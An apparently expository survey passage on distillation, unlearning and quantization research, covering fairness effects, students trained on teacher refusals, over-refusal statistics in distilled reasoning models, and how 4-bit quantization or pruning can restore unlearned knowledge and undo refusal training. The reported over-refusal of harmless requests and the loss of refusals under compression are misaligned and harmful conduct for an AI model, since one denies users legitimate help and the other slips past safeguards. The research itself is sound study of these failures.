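Distillation raised average accuracy on both imbalanced datasets with many classes but lowered it on their hardest classes. On imbalanced CIFAR-10, however, accuracy on the hardest class rose by more than four points, and on balanced ImageNet it fell on the hardest classes even though they were not rare. Lukasik and colleagues conclude that rarity alone does not predict harm, since a network may be able to learn a class from a few examples. The loss on imbalanced CIFAR-100 is small in absolute terms. Of the 1,000 test images in the ten worst classes, the network without a teacher classified about 23 correctly and the distilled one about 9.

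The ImageNet result is more reliable because it recurred in other pairs of networks. The ten worst classes lost 0.4 to 3.8 points of accuracy in all six combinations of teacher and student size. The drop was not clearly related to the difference in size between teacher and student.

The teacher's errors explain part of the harm. On imbalanced CIFAR-100, Lukasik and colleagues sorted the classes into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five of the groups, the teacher on average gave a wrong class more probability than the correct one, and the student was generally less accurate than the teacher in those groups. They then lowered α, to zero if necessary, for each class that the teacher handled badly on held-out images. Accuracy on the ten worst classes rose from 0.87% to 4.20%, and average accuracy rose too. The same correction did not help on the hardest hundred classes of imbalanced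 ImageNet, where there may have been too few examples to learn from either the teacher or the true labels.

Distillation can also lower accuracy for some groups within a class. In an income-prediction test using a different kind of model, a random forest, distillation raised overall accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

### How temperature changes what the student copies

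Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, distilled a 50-layer ImageNet classifier into an 18-layer one at several temperatures, with five training runs for each. They divided each class's accuracy by the network's overall accuracy and counted the classes where this ratio differed significantly between two sets of networks.

| Temperature | Student's accuracy | Classes that differ from the student without a teacher | Classes that differ from the teacher |
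|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.93% | 77 | 314 |
| 5 | 69.85% | 190 | 218 |
| 10 | 70.83% | 408 | 86 |

About 50 classes would be expected by chance, so counts of 77 and 86 are only slightly above noise. The counts include both classes that gained and classes that lost. At a temperature of 2, the student has nearly the same relative strengths and weaknesses as a student trained without a teacher. At 10, its relative strengths and weaknesses are nearly the same as the teacher's, although it is still about five points less accurate.

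Whether this closer copying is desirable depends on the teacher. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou also trained networks to recognise smiles in the celebrity photographs, and compared error rates for younger and older people. The largest gap was 6.11 points for the student trained without a teacher, 4.98 for the student distilled at a temperature of 10, and 4.69 for the teacher. The teacher was fairer than the student trained alone, so copying it helped. The improvement did not continue at temperatures of 20 to 40, where the teacher's probabilities are almost equal.

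### Inheriting a bias, or the lack of one

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, set up the opposite case. They trained networks to classify the gender of faces from seven racial groups. A student trained without a teacher, on a suitably mixed set of photographs, was about equally accurate for every group. The teacher, trained on a different mix, was more accurate on average but relatively inaccurate for one group.

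The student then trained on its own fair mix again, with the teacher's probabilities as an additional target. Its overall accuracy rose, but less for the group on which the teacher was weak, so the student became unfair even though its training photographs were fair.

Ojha and colleagues explain such transfers geometrically. A label shows only which side of a decision boundary an example is on, but the teacher's probability also indicates how far away it is. For a linear classifier with two inputs, three such distances determine the teacher's boundary exactly, provided the three examples are not on one line. A student can therefore learn behaviour that the distillation examples never directly test. One teacher, trained on images with altered colours, gave the same answer for 92.5% of images when their colours changed. The figure was 71.3% for a student trained without the teacher and 82.1%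 for a distilled student that had not seen any altered images. Transfer was weaker when the teacher was a transformer and the student an older type of image network.

A teacher can pass on good habits in the same way. Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, used large teachers whose training had specifically protected the worst-off group in datasets with shortcuts, such as the waterbird task. Accuracy on the worst-off group was:

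| Dataset | Teacher | Student, labels only | Student, half labels and half teacher | Student, teacher only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.4% | 33.8% | 67.9% | 84.9% |
| Celebrity hair colour | 90.0% | 44.1% | 62.0% | 84.4% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 76.7% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 74.0% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 77.7% | 14.1% | 46.2% | 51.0% |

The worst-off group did better as the teacher was given more weight. By contrast, in the experiments by Lukasik and colleagues, the hardest classes did better when weight was returned to the labels. The results differ because the labels in the waterbird task mostly agree with the shortcut, which this teacher had learned to ignore. Neither the teacher nor the labels are safer in general, so a developer has to know which works worse for a rare group.

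Even with the best setting, the students scored 3 to 7 points below their teachers on three of the datasets and 27 points below on MultiNLI. Average accuracy on MultiNLI also fell by 24 points, so the smaller network had become worse at the task overall, not just on its rare cases.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Distillation can also repair a network after pruning. Khan and Tiwari deleted the top 12 of the 28 layers of Laya, the decision model whose margins they had measured, and then trained what was left for two passes over 2,818 items. The full model's probabilities were the only target. For comparison, they trained another copy on the labels. The share of decisions that differed from the full model's was:

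| Test items | Before retraining | Distilled | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of item used in training | 44.0% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| A new question format | 25.3% | 11.4% | 15.4% |
| Public benchmark questions | 62.5% | 45.0% | 44.4% |

Distillation undid 80% of the flips on familiar items, 55% on the new format and 28% on the public questions. The student's accuracy on familiar items also returned to 87.4%, compared with 88.0% for the full model, so a developer who tested only those items would conclude that distillation had repaired the model. The student had learned the teacher's answers to the kinds of questions it was trained on, and little of that carried over to other kinds.

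Many of the flips behind the 45% figure replace one poor guess with another, because the full model was right on only 37% of the public questions and most of its decisions there were close. Khan and Tiwari did not test whether more varied training items would have helped. The teacher's probabilities seem to have mattered less than the retraining itself, because labels did about as well on familiar items and on the public questions.

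Retraining a lightly damaged model made it less faithful to the original. With only eight layers deleted, distillation raised the flip rate on familiar items from 2.5% to 5.8%, even though accuracy rose slightly. A student can get better at a task while moving away from the decisions that people tested and approved in the original.

### Students trained on refusals

A chat model that serves as a student usually knows how to refuse before distillation starts, so the fairest baseline is that same model beforehand. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, used this baseline. They collected the replies of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned smaller chat models on them, to make the students refuse more reliably. A judge model then rated the students'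 replies to 3,150 other prompts. The share of unsafe replies was:

| Student | Before | After training on all of the teacher's replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

The teacher's own rate was 3.1%, so the students' failures were not simply copied from the teacher. The rise for Llama could be due to chance, but the other two rises are too large for that. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

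The teacher's more elaborate replies seem to be partly responsible. About a third of them were "boundary" cases, which discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing. Small students may have learned to discuss these subjects without learning to be careful. When Zhang and colleagues removed these cases, two of the students ended up safer than they had started.

Gemma still gave more than twice as many unsafe replies as before, so something else must have contributed. Any fine-tuning can overwrite earlier training, and all three students also got worse at math problems. A comparison with fine-tuning on unrelated text would show how much of the damage comes from copying a teacher. The tests also do not show whether the students that learned only simple refusals began to refuse harmless requests.

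*ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a 25.3% safety gain for a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model after training on replies from Qwen3-8B, again with a loss of reasoning ability. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models are themselves students, trained on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

Models with additional safety training can also refuse more harmless requests. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student refused 1.6% of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, while two versions with additional safety training refused 41.2% and 36.4%.

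A student does not always inherit its teacher's over-refusal, however. *SafeSteer* (2026) steered a teacher until it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, then used it to train a student for safety. In all four models tested, neither the student nor the model it started from over-refused. This contrasts with the inherited bias in the face experiment and suggests that the distillation method can limit what a student copies.

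### Students trained on reasoning

Developers often distil reasoning to make small models better at mathematics or code, without refusal in mind. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared such students with ordinary chat models of matching size. Refusals moved in both directions:

| Test | Chat models | Distilled reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless moral questions refused | 0.5% | 32.0% |
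| Questions about events after the training data ended, refused | 24.5% | 8.2% |
| Adversarial harmful prompts resisted | 80% | 20% |

The distilled models refused more often than the matching chat models when an answer was harmless, and less often when there was reason to decline. A uniform shift toward refusing or complying cannot produce this pattern, so the distilled models were worse at telling the two cases apart. However, they may not have been trained from those same chat models, and some of the difference may have existed before distillation.

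Kini and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned directly on written reasoning, which they treat as a separate method. These models came close to having refusal as a true default answer. They refused 82.7% of the harmless moral questions and more than 73% of news questions, whether or not the events fell within their training data. Yet their replies to a different set of prompts became more toxic, with the toxicity score rising from 17.7% to 41.9%.

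*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) offers a possible reason for such erratic refusals. In an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek student, the first sentence of reasoning largely determined whether the model would refuse. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the decision developed more gradually. The paper suggests that distilled students may imitate the form of deliberation without its full function. This is a conjecture, since the two models differ in many other ways, but it fits the earlier point that a few early tokens can determine a whole reply.

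### Behaviour without the hidden knowledge

A student learns from its teacher's outputs, so knowledge that never affects those outputs should not reach the student. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this with small language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model on equal amounts of English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

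Both students learned to match the English-only model almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues then trained them on Korean. The student that had started from the bilingual model relearned the language quickly, while the one that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as a model with no previous training in Korean. Two models can therefore behave alike while one still holds knowledge that a little training will bring back. An arithmetic experiment, in which the skills to remove were multiplication and division, had the same outcome.

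A developer rarely has a teacher that never saw the unwanted material. Lee and colleagues therefore took the bilingual model, suppressed its Korean with three standard unlearning methods, and distilled each resulting model into a randomly initialized student. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. The benefit was smaller when unlearning had worked poorly. One arithmetic teacher still solved 6.8% of the problems it should have forgotten and only 62% of those it should have kept, and its student resisted relearning less than the others did.

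Starting from random weights takes about as much computation as training a new model. A variant that needs less computation shrinks the unlearned model's weights, adds noise, and uses distillation to repair the damage. Heavier damage removes more of the hidden knowledge but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, the variant resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the computation. It also slowed relearning of knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons in Gemma-2-2B, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair used too little text, only 0.015% as much as the original training.

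These results are compatible with the colour experiment, in which a student learned its teacher's insensitivity to colour even though the training images never tested for it. That insensitivity also affects the teacher's probabilities for ordinary images, so the student could learn it from them. When a teacher suppresses its Korean well, its outputs contain hardly any trace of the language for a student to learn from.

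Distillation could remove refusal in the same way it removes unwanted knowledge. A teacher that answers only mathematics and coding questions during distillation rarely has reason to refuse. A student with random starting weights would therefore see few refusals to learn from, even if the teacher reliably refuses harmful requests elsewhere. A student that starts as a chat model already refuses some requests, but this training does not reinforce that behavior.

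## Unlearning experiments: what replaces the removed knowledge, and what returns

Most unlearning methods minimise

total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss,

where the forget loss applies to the forget set, the retain loss applies to the retain set, and α sets the balance. Every forget loss makes the right answer less likely, but only some of them specify what should take its place.

### Where each loss pushes the output

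Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to y, the answer it should forget. The main forget losses are:

| Method | Loss to minimise | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | log p(y) | None specified |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log[p(y) / p₀(y)]) | None specified |
| Random labels | −log p(ỹ), for a random label ỹ | All labels equally, on average |
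| Refusal training | −log p("I don't know") | The refusal |
| Scrambled representations (RMU) | ‖h − c·u‖² | A meaningless internal state |

p₀(y) is the probability before unlearning, σ is the logistic function and β is a setting. In the last row, h stands for the activations in one layer, u for a fixed random direction and c for a chosen length. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) write the first two losses in this form in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*.

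Gradient ascent doesn't specify a replacement for the forgotten answer, but it raises some outputs more than others. If a model chooses among a fixed set of answers, a step of size η lowers the score of the forgotten answer by η · (1 − p(y)) and raises every other score by η times that answer's probability. Suppose a model gives 90% to the right town, 6% to another town and 4% to "I don't know". After ten steps of size 1, the right town has about 6%, the other town 77% and "I don't know" 16%. The other town started with 1.5 times the probability of "I don't know" and ends with almost five times. The runner-up therefore gains most, as it does when noise flips a close decision. In a real network the scores share weights, so unrelated outputs can rise as well. The loss also has no lower limit, so training can continue until the model stops working.

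NPO starts with the same step as gradient ascent but scales it down as the answer becomes less likely. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2p(y)^β / (p(y)^β + p₀(y)^β), where p(y) is the answer's current probability and p₀(y) is its original probability. With β = 1, this factor is 1 at the start, 0.18 when the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and 0.02 when it has fallen to a hundredth.

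Training on random labels pushes a model toward giving every label the same probability. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) analyses a two-label classifier trained only on randomly labelled forget examples, with a small penalty on large weights. If training continues long enough, which is far longer than engineers train in practice, the average score goes to zero for every input, including inputs outside the forget set. A score of zero means 50% for each label regardless of the class frequencies, so this default differs from the optimal constant solution.

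Scrambling gives the later layers an internal state unlike any they received in training. If this state has the same effect as an unfamiliar input, the model may give a default answer, but the loss does not determine which one.

### What appears in place of the answer

A classifier that forgets some images of a class may still label them correctly. Dolgova and Stich deleted half of the couch images from CIFAR-100's training set. A network retrained without those images still labelled 47.4% of them "couch", because it had learned from the other half. The figure was 68.6% for networks that unlearned the images through gradient ascent and 73.2% for those that used random labels.

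These figures show how often the old label remains, but not which label replaces it. Dolgova and Stich provide indirect evidence from a small network they trained on the remaining images most similar to the deleted ones. For the deleted images, the network's three most likely labels held more than 90% of the probability. The natural replacements are therefore probably a few similar classes, whereas random labels spread the targets over all 100 classes.

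Language models can produce stranger replacements. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that came second among 26 teams in an unlearning competition. The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter chat model with NPO and two retain losses. One copy forgot too much and the other too little, so they merged the two. When asked for an email address from the forget set, the merged model answered with a long string of sixes. It gave the correct birth date for a person in the retain set, but answered with sixes again when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in.

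On 50 common-knowledge questions, the model's score fell from 0.88 to 0.35. Xu and colleagues suggest that repeating a digit was an easy way to reduce the training loss, because part of the forget set consisted of short biographies full of phone numbers and other digits. They did not test this by unlearning a set without digits. They also wrote the 50 questions to follow the patterns of forget-set questions, so the model's general knowledge probably declined less than its score on them. On a broad multiple-choice test, the merged model scored 0.480, between the scores of the two models it combined (0.431 and 0.491).

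The competition's measures mostly failed to detect the problem. In a local run, the merged model scored 0.939 for forgetting and retention combined. A test for recognising forgotten training examples scored 0.501, where 0.5 is chance.

In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) tested an unlearning method on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. For each question to forget, the method samples several answers from the model, favours those that share little wording with the model's original answer, and trains the model on the chosen one. With this single method, the models often settled on fluent answers containing invented facts, gibberish, or refusals such as "There is no public information". Nothing in the training rewarded refusals, so the models had presumably given such phrases some probability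 already.

NPO had a more systematic effect because it could make the right answer the least likely one. Scholten and colleagues made 84 of the forgotten questions multiple-choice and reworded the correct answers. Where NPO had left one option with a very low probability, that option was often correct, so a person could often recover the forgotten fact by picking the least likely option. A model that had never learned the answer would not systematically rank it last.

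Training a model to answer "I don't know" hid knowledge without removing it. When Scholten and colleagues made such a model continue from the words "The answer is:", it gave much of the information it was meant to forget.

Refusal training also seems to affect questions that the model should still answer. Across 100 settings per method, neither "I don't know" training nor a variant that also penalises the true answer achieved strong forgetting without lowering scores on retained questions and general facts. Refusing those questions would lower the scores, which measure overlap with the correct wording, but so would answering them wrongly. Refusals could plausibly spread because a model can reduce its training loss by making one phrase more likely for questions about any author, which is easier than learning which authors to forget.

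### Damage close to the forgotten examples

Dolgova and Stich compare each unlearned network with one retrained without the forget set, which separates a method's side effects from the unavoidable effects of having less data. They find that the side effects occur mostly on examples similar to the forgotten ones.

A linear model shows why unlearning one example adds more error on similar examples. Its prediction for an example x is θ·x, where θ holds the weights. A gradient-ascent step on a forgotten example x_f changes θ by a multiple of x_f, so the prediction for another example x_q changes by the same multiple of x_q·x_f. On average, the added squared error is roughly proportional to (x_q·x_f)². If all examples have length 1, the added error is about 81 times as large when x_q·x_f is 0.9 as when it is 0.1.

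Networks that classify handwritten digits behaved in the same way. After Dolgova and Stich made them forget the digit 9, the digits most similar to a 9 lost the most accuracy, both with gradient ascent and with random labels. On CIFAR-100, with half of the couches deleted, accuracy was:

| Network | All test images | New images of couches | Couches in the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 72.1% | 49.6% | 99.7% |
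| Gradient ascent | 69.6% | 31.0% | 66.6% |
| Random labels | 67.9% | 50.2% | 88.2% |
| Targets from similar images | 70.8% | 43.0% | 97.4% |

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 2.5 points overall but by 18.6 points on new images of couches. The resulting model also gave the deleted couches their old label more often than a retrained model did, so the method damaged recognition of couches in general without properly forgetting the chosen ones. Random labels lowered overall accuracy by 4.2 points but did not lower accuracy on new couches. The class label is therefore only a rough guide to which images are close to the deleted ones. When Dolgova and Stich sorted images by the similarity of their internal representations, accuracy generally fell most on the closest ones.

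The last row replaces the random labels with predictions from the small network trained on similar images. This reduces the damage because these predictions resemble those of a retrained network. Further training on the retain set helps less. In the linear analysis, it can fully restore predictions for retained training examples, but not for new examples that resemble the forgotten ones.

In language models, text can be close to the forget set in form as well as subject. The question about the Eiffel Tower had the same pattern as the forget set but a different topic. Scholten and colleagues also examined words from the TOFU forget set where they occurred in unrelated Wikipedia text. NPO lowered the probability of these words by an average of 12 percentage points compared with a model never trained on the forget set, and some fell from near certainty to almost zero.

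These experiments did not measure damage by demographic group, but they suggest a risk for minorities. If several members of a small group ask a company to delete their data, the examples closest to the deleted ones will often belong to other members of that group. The group then loses training data and suffers most of the side effects. Nobody has tested this prediction here, and evidence on rare classes in pruned networks cannot settle it because pruning has no forget set.

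The damage from unlearning may be harder to keep local in smaller networks. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (Alon and Dar, 2025) varied the width of image classifiers and tuned each unlearning method separately for each width. In networks wide enough to memorise their training data, unlearning could change decisions around the forgotten images and leave most others unchanged. Narrower networks gained less from unlearning, so a model that has already lost capacity might be a poor candidate for it.

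### The same edit after different training

The result of unlearning also depends on the order in which a model learned its data. Yu and colleagues prove this for linear models that train on two datasets in opposite orders and then unlearn a third set by gradient ascent. The two models begin unlearning with slightly different weights, and each step multiplies the part of this difference that affects the forget set by a factor greater than one. If the factor is 1.1, that part grows about tenfold in 24 steps. Because the models keep moving apart, they cannot both stay close to a model retrained without the forget set.

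The proof covers methods that use only the forget set. A retain loss adds information that could correct the divergence, but this may take a lot of retain data.

Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned five language models on instructions, invented facts, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They placed the refusals first, second, third or last, then made the models unlearn them. In Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 if the model had learned refusals first, but by only 2.9 if it had learned them last. Refusals learned last were the slowest to unlearn in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Both exceptions used SimNPO, a variant of NPO that leaves out p₀(y). In some models, the accuracy lost on mathematics problems as a side effect also differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

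In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-3B three replies to each of 40 unsafe prompts: a refusal and two differently worded unsafe answers. They tried all six possible training orders, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the unsafe answers. In two orders, both unsafe answers became less likely than the refusal, but in the other four, only the targeted wording became less likely. Because the algorithm and forget set were identical, the training order determined whether unlearning one harmful answer also suppressed its paraphrase. With one model and 40 prompts, the two-to-four split is weak evidence of how common each outcome is.

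### Forgotten text returns at 4 bits

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantizing an unlearned model can bring the forgotten material back. They used news articles and the Harry Potter novels as forget sets and combined gradient ascent or NPO with two kinds of retain loss. One trains on the correct retained text, and the other keeps the model's probabilities for that text close to the original ones. For the novels, the scores were:

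| Model | Novel text reproduced, full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | Retained knowledge, full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, correct text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 | 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, original probabilities | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
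| NPO, correct text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
| NPO, original probabilities | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |

At full precision, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they should have forgotten, averaged over the methods with a retain loss. At 4 bits, they kept 83%. In the fifth row, for example, 13.0 is 13% of the original model's full-precision score, and 75.6 is 89% of its 4-bit score. The retrained model's score barely changes with quantization, so quantization alone does not produce the text, and the knowledge must still have been in the unlearned models' weights.

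Quantization also undid some of the side effects of unlearning. Three of the four models with a retain loss answered more retained questions correctly at 4 bits than at full precision, and all four ended close to the quantized original. The errors therefore go toward the model as it was before unlearning. The model trained with gradient ascent alone seems to be an exception, but it had also lost all the knowledge it was meant to retain.

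### Why small edits vanish in rounding

Zhang and colleagues attribute the return of the removed knowledge to the small size of the edits. Developers unlearn with small steps, and retain losses discourage large changes, so the new weights lie close to the old ones. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 200. At 4 bits, the permitted values are 25 apart, so a weight that unlearning moves from 5 to 8 rounds to 0 both before and after. At 8 bits, they are about 1.56 apart, so the weight rounds to 4.7 before the edit and 7.8 after. *QUAIL* (2026) likewise explains that if enough weights round to the same values as before, the quantized versions of the original and unlearned models are almost identical.

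The account is incomplete, because small edits to many weights can survive coarse rounding. Suppose the permitted values are 25 apart and a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between them. An edit of 3 then carries the weight across a rounding boundary 3 times in 25. Each crossing moves the rounded weight by 25, so the change is still 3 on average. Rounding adds noise to the edit but preserves its overall direction. The edit disappears only if the edited weights lie where they rarely cross a boundary.

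Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, trace this condition to the training software. Several popular unlearning programs, including the one Zhang and colleagues used, store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Between 0.016 and 0.031, the values this format can represent are about 0.00012 apart. A typical unlearning step of 0.00001 is much smaller than half that gap, so a weight in this range rounds back to its old value after every step. A step of that size can change only weights below about 0.004, where the representable values are closer together.

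As a result, 83% to 95% of the weights did not change in the standard setups that Yuan and Yuan measured. Nearly all the changes were to weights close to zero, which coarse 4-bit formats round together and pruning removes first.

To test this, Yuan and Yuan changed only how the program rounded weights after each step. Stochastic rounding moves a weight up or down at random, with odds that make the average correct. After quantization to FP4, a 4-bit format, models trained with ordinary rounding scored 30.2 for reproducing forgotten news text, and those trained with stochastic rounding scored 0.09. Those models had unlearned far more than necessary, so Yuan and Yuan also compared models from earlier in training. Quantization raised the scores of these earlier models by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding in training and by 2.1 points with stochastic rounding, averaged over three runs each.

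A second experiment avoided 16-bit storage. In a 1-billion-parameter model, Yuan and Yuan restricted unlearning to weights near zero, weights far from zero, or randomly chosen weights, with the same number in each group. After quantization, the forgotten answers became 26.2 points more likely when unlearning had changed only weights near zero, and slightly less likely with the other two groups. Editing weights near zero is therefore enough to make the forgotten answers return. In a 7-billion-parameter model, restricting unlearning to weights near zero reproduced only part of this effect, so the size of the edits also matters.

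The result also depends on which build a person uses. Zhang and colleagues report similar results for three 4-bit methods, but do not say how many weights shared a scale in two of them. With GPTQ, which uses sample text to reduce rounding errors, Yuan and Yuan found that the news score rose by 10.1 points when a whole row of weights shared a scale and by 2.1 when 128 weights did. When more weights share a scale, more of the small ones usually round to zero, but this comparison comes from a single training run.

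Whether removed knowledge returns also depends on its type. In Yuan and Yuan's news experiment, quantization brought back the exact wording, but question-answering scores fell slightly, from 49.4 to 48.4. In a separate experiment on knowledge about cyberattacks, accuracy was 34.0% before quantization and 33.4% after.

One remedy is to make larger edits or place them differently. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate but updated only the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten text. For gradient ascent with the second retain loss, this lowered the score for the novels at 4 bits from 75.6 to 16.4, but retained knowledge also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) concentrates the edit in small added matrices, which preserved strong forgetting at 4 bits and improved retained knowledge in some settings. With the method in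 *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), quantizing to 4 bits raised the score for reproducing news text by 4.7 points but did not change the score for the novels.

Unlearning by changing internal representations does not guarantee that the knowledge stays removed after quantization. *KUDA* (2026), which uses this method, reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits, but Yuan and Yuan saw severe recovery with RMU in a 1-billion-parameter model. Stochastic rounding can also damage knowledge the model should keep, because weights that had been frozen now change. In one Qwen2.5-1.5B experiment with an unchanged learning rate, the probability of retained answers was 26% with stochastic rounding and 86% with ordinary rounding, although the model with ordinary rounding had forgotten little.

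Refusals can disappear for the same reason as other small edits. Yuan and Yuan fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on refusal templates with the same 16-bit storage, and both FP4 quantization and pruning 20% of the weights undid some of that training. If a developer adds refusals with very small steps, a compressed copy may therefore comply more often. This argument does not apply to refusals learned through larger steps or with weights stored at higher precision during training.

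### Returns without compression

Forgotten material can also come back during later unlearning. In *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave image classifiers a long series of unlearning requests. When each request covered a random 1% of the training images, all five methods became worse at forgetting. After the last request, accuracy on the images to forget was about 33% higher than after a single request.

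When each request covered a whole class, two methods that use random labels kept forgetting the newest class fairly well, but many classes forgotten earlier came back, even though the networks had not seen those images again. Shi and colleagues propose that successive requests push the weights along shared directions. Later updates must then shrink or reverse direction to keep the weights from growing without limit, and reversed updates can cancel earlier forgetting. They measured smaller updates and changes of sign around the requests where classes returned. Their theory concerns simplified models and doesn't predict which classes will come back.

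Fine-tuned language models may have a more general tendency to return to their pretrained behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls this elasticity and measures it through compression, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. When something disturbs the model, its ability to compress a large dataset changes less than its ability to compress a small one. If the change is exactly inversely proportional to dataset size, and the pretraining data is a thousand times as large as the fine-tuning data, compression of the fine-tuning data changes a thousand times as much as compression of the pretraining data.

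*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the supporting experiments. Training a model back toward its unaligned behaviour gave a lower loss than training it toward aligned behaviour. Larger models reverted faster at first, and models with deeper alignment also reverted faster. The original study acknowledges that its theory depends on an untested assumption about how the data is distributed, and that testing throughout pretraining and alignment was too expensive.

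Those experiments disturb the model by training it further. Rounding and pruning involve no training, so the amount of pretraining data has no obvious way to pull the weights back. The return at 4 bits has a more specific cause, the size and position of the latest edits. It takes the model back to its state just before unlearning, when in these experiments it had already been fine-tuned on the material to forget.

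In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, refusals were usually hardest to unlearn when the model had just learned them, and often much easier after it had trained on other subjects. This also counts against a simple rule that whatever a model learned last is the easiest to remove.

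## Before-and-after benchmarks of compressed language models

The usual way to check a compressed language model is to compare its scores on the same tests before and after compression. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* also compared individual answers, using chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families. Across six quantization methods and seven tests, accuracy mostly changed by less than two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised that count by another 20 to 40%.

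Compression turns nearly as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong. This seems odd because a right answer on a four-option test can go wrong in three ways, but a wrong answer can become right in only one. The paper attributes the result to models giving their wrong answers with smaller margins. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama-2-70B's top option led the second by 0.76 in probability when the model was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

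Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 four-option questions right before compression. After compression, it gets 30 of those 600 wrong and changes its answer on 53 of the 400 it had missed. If a third of those 53 new answers are right, the model gains 18 right answers and its accuracy falls by 1.2 points. The real share is usually above a third because the three remaining options are not equally likely. If it is half, accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, even though 83 answers have changed.

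Rounding to fewer bits usually caused more flips, but the choice of method could matter more than the number of bits. An 8-bit method that rounds both the weights and the activations (the network's intermediate values) changed 36% of Yi-34B's right answers, while a 4-bit method that rounds only the weights changed 3.4%. Deleting the last layers of Llama-2-13B hardly affected its accuracy, but flips rose almost in proportion to the number of layers deleted. In Laya, however, deleting four layers changed almost no decisions.

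The flips mattered more when the models had to write. GPT-4 graded their answers to 80 two-part writing and reasoning tasks on a ten-point scale. The original Llama-2-70B scored 7.43, and its quantized versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. In the answers the researchers read themselves, the 4-bit model ignored instructions more often, for example by not starting a story with the given sentence. Some smaller models scored slightly higher after quantization, which the paper attributes to noise in the grading.

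The paper also recommends reporting the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which had a rank correlation of 0.98 with flips on MMLU. Felicio found that this divergence can misrank compressed models that came from different originals and ran on different texts. In 11% of these comparisons, the model with the lower divergence had changed more decisions. When total variation was used instead, this happened in 1%.

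### Answers that a pruned model recognises but does not produce

The same compressed model can lose little accuracy in one language and a lot in another. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, used this difference to study what happens to the answers a model loses when compressed. They removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda, a pruning method that ranks weights by their size and by how strongly their inputs are active. They then asked questions in nine languages and provided a passage to answer each question from. Accuracy on open answers fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili.

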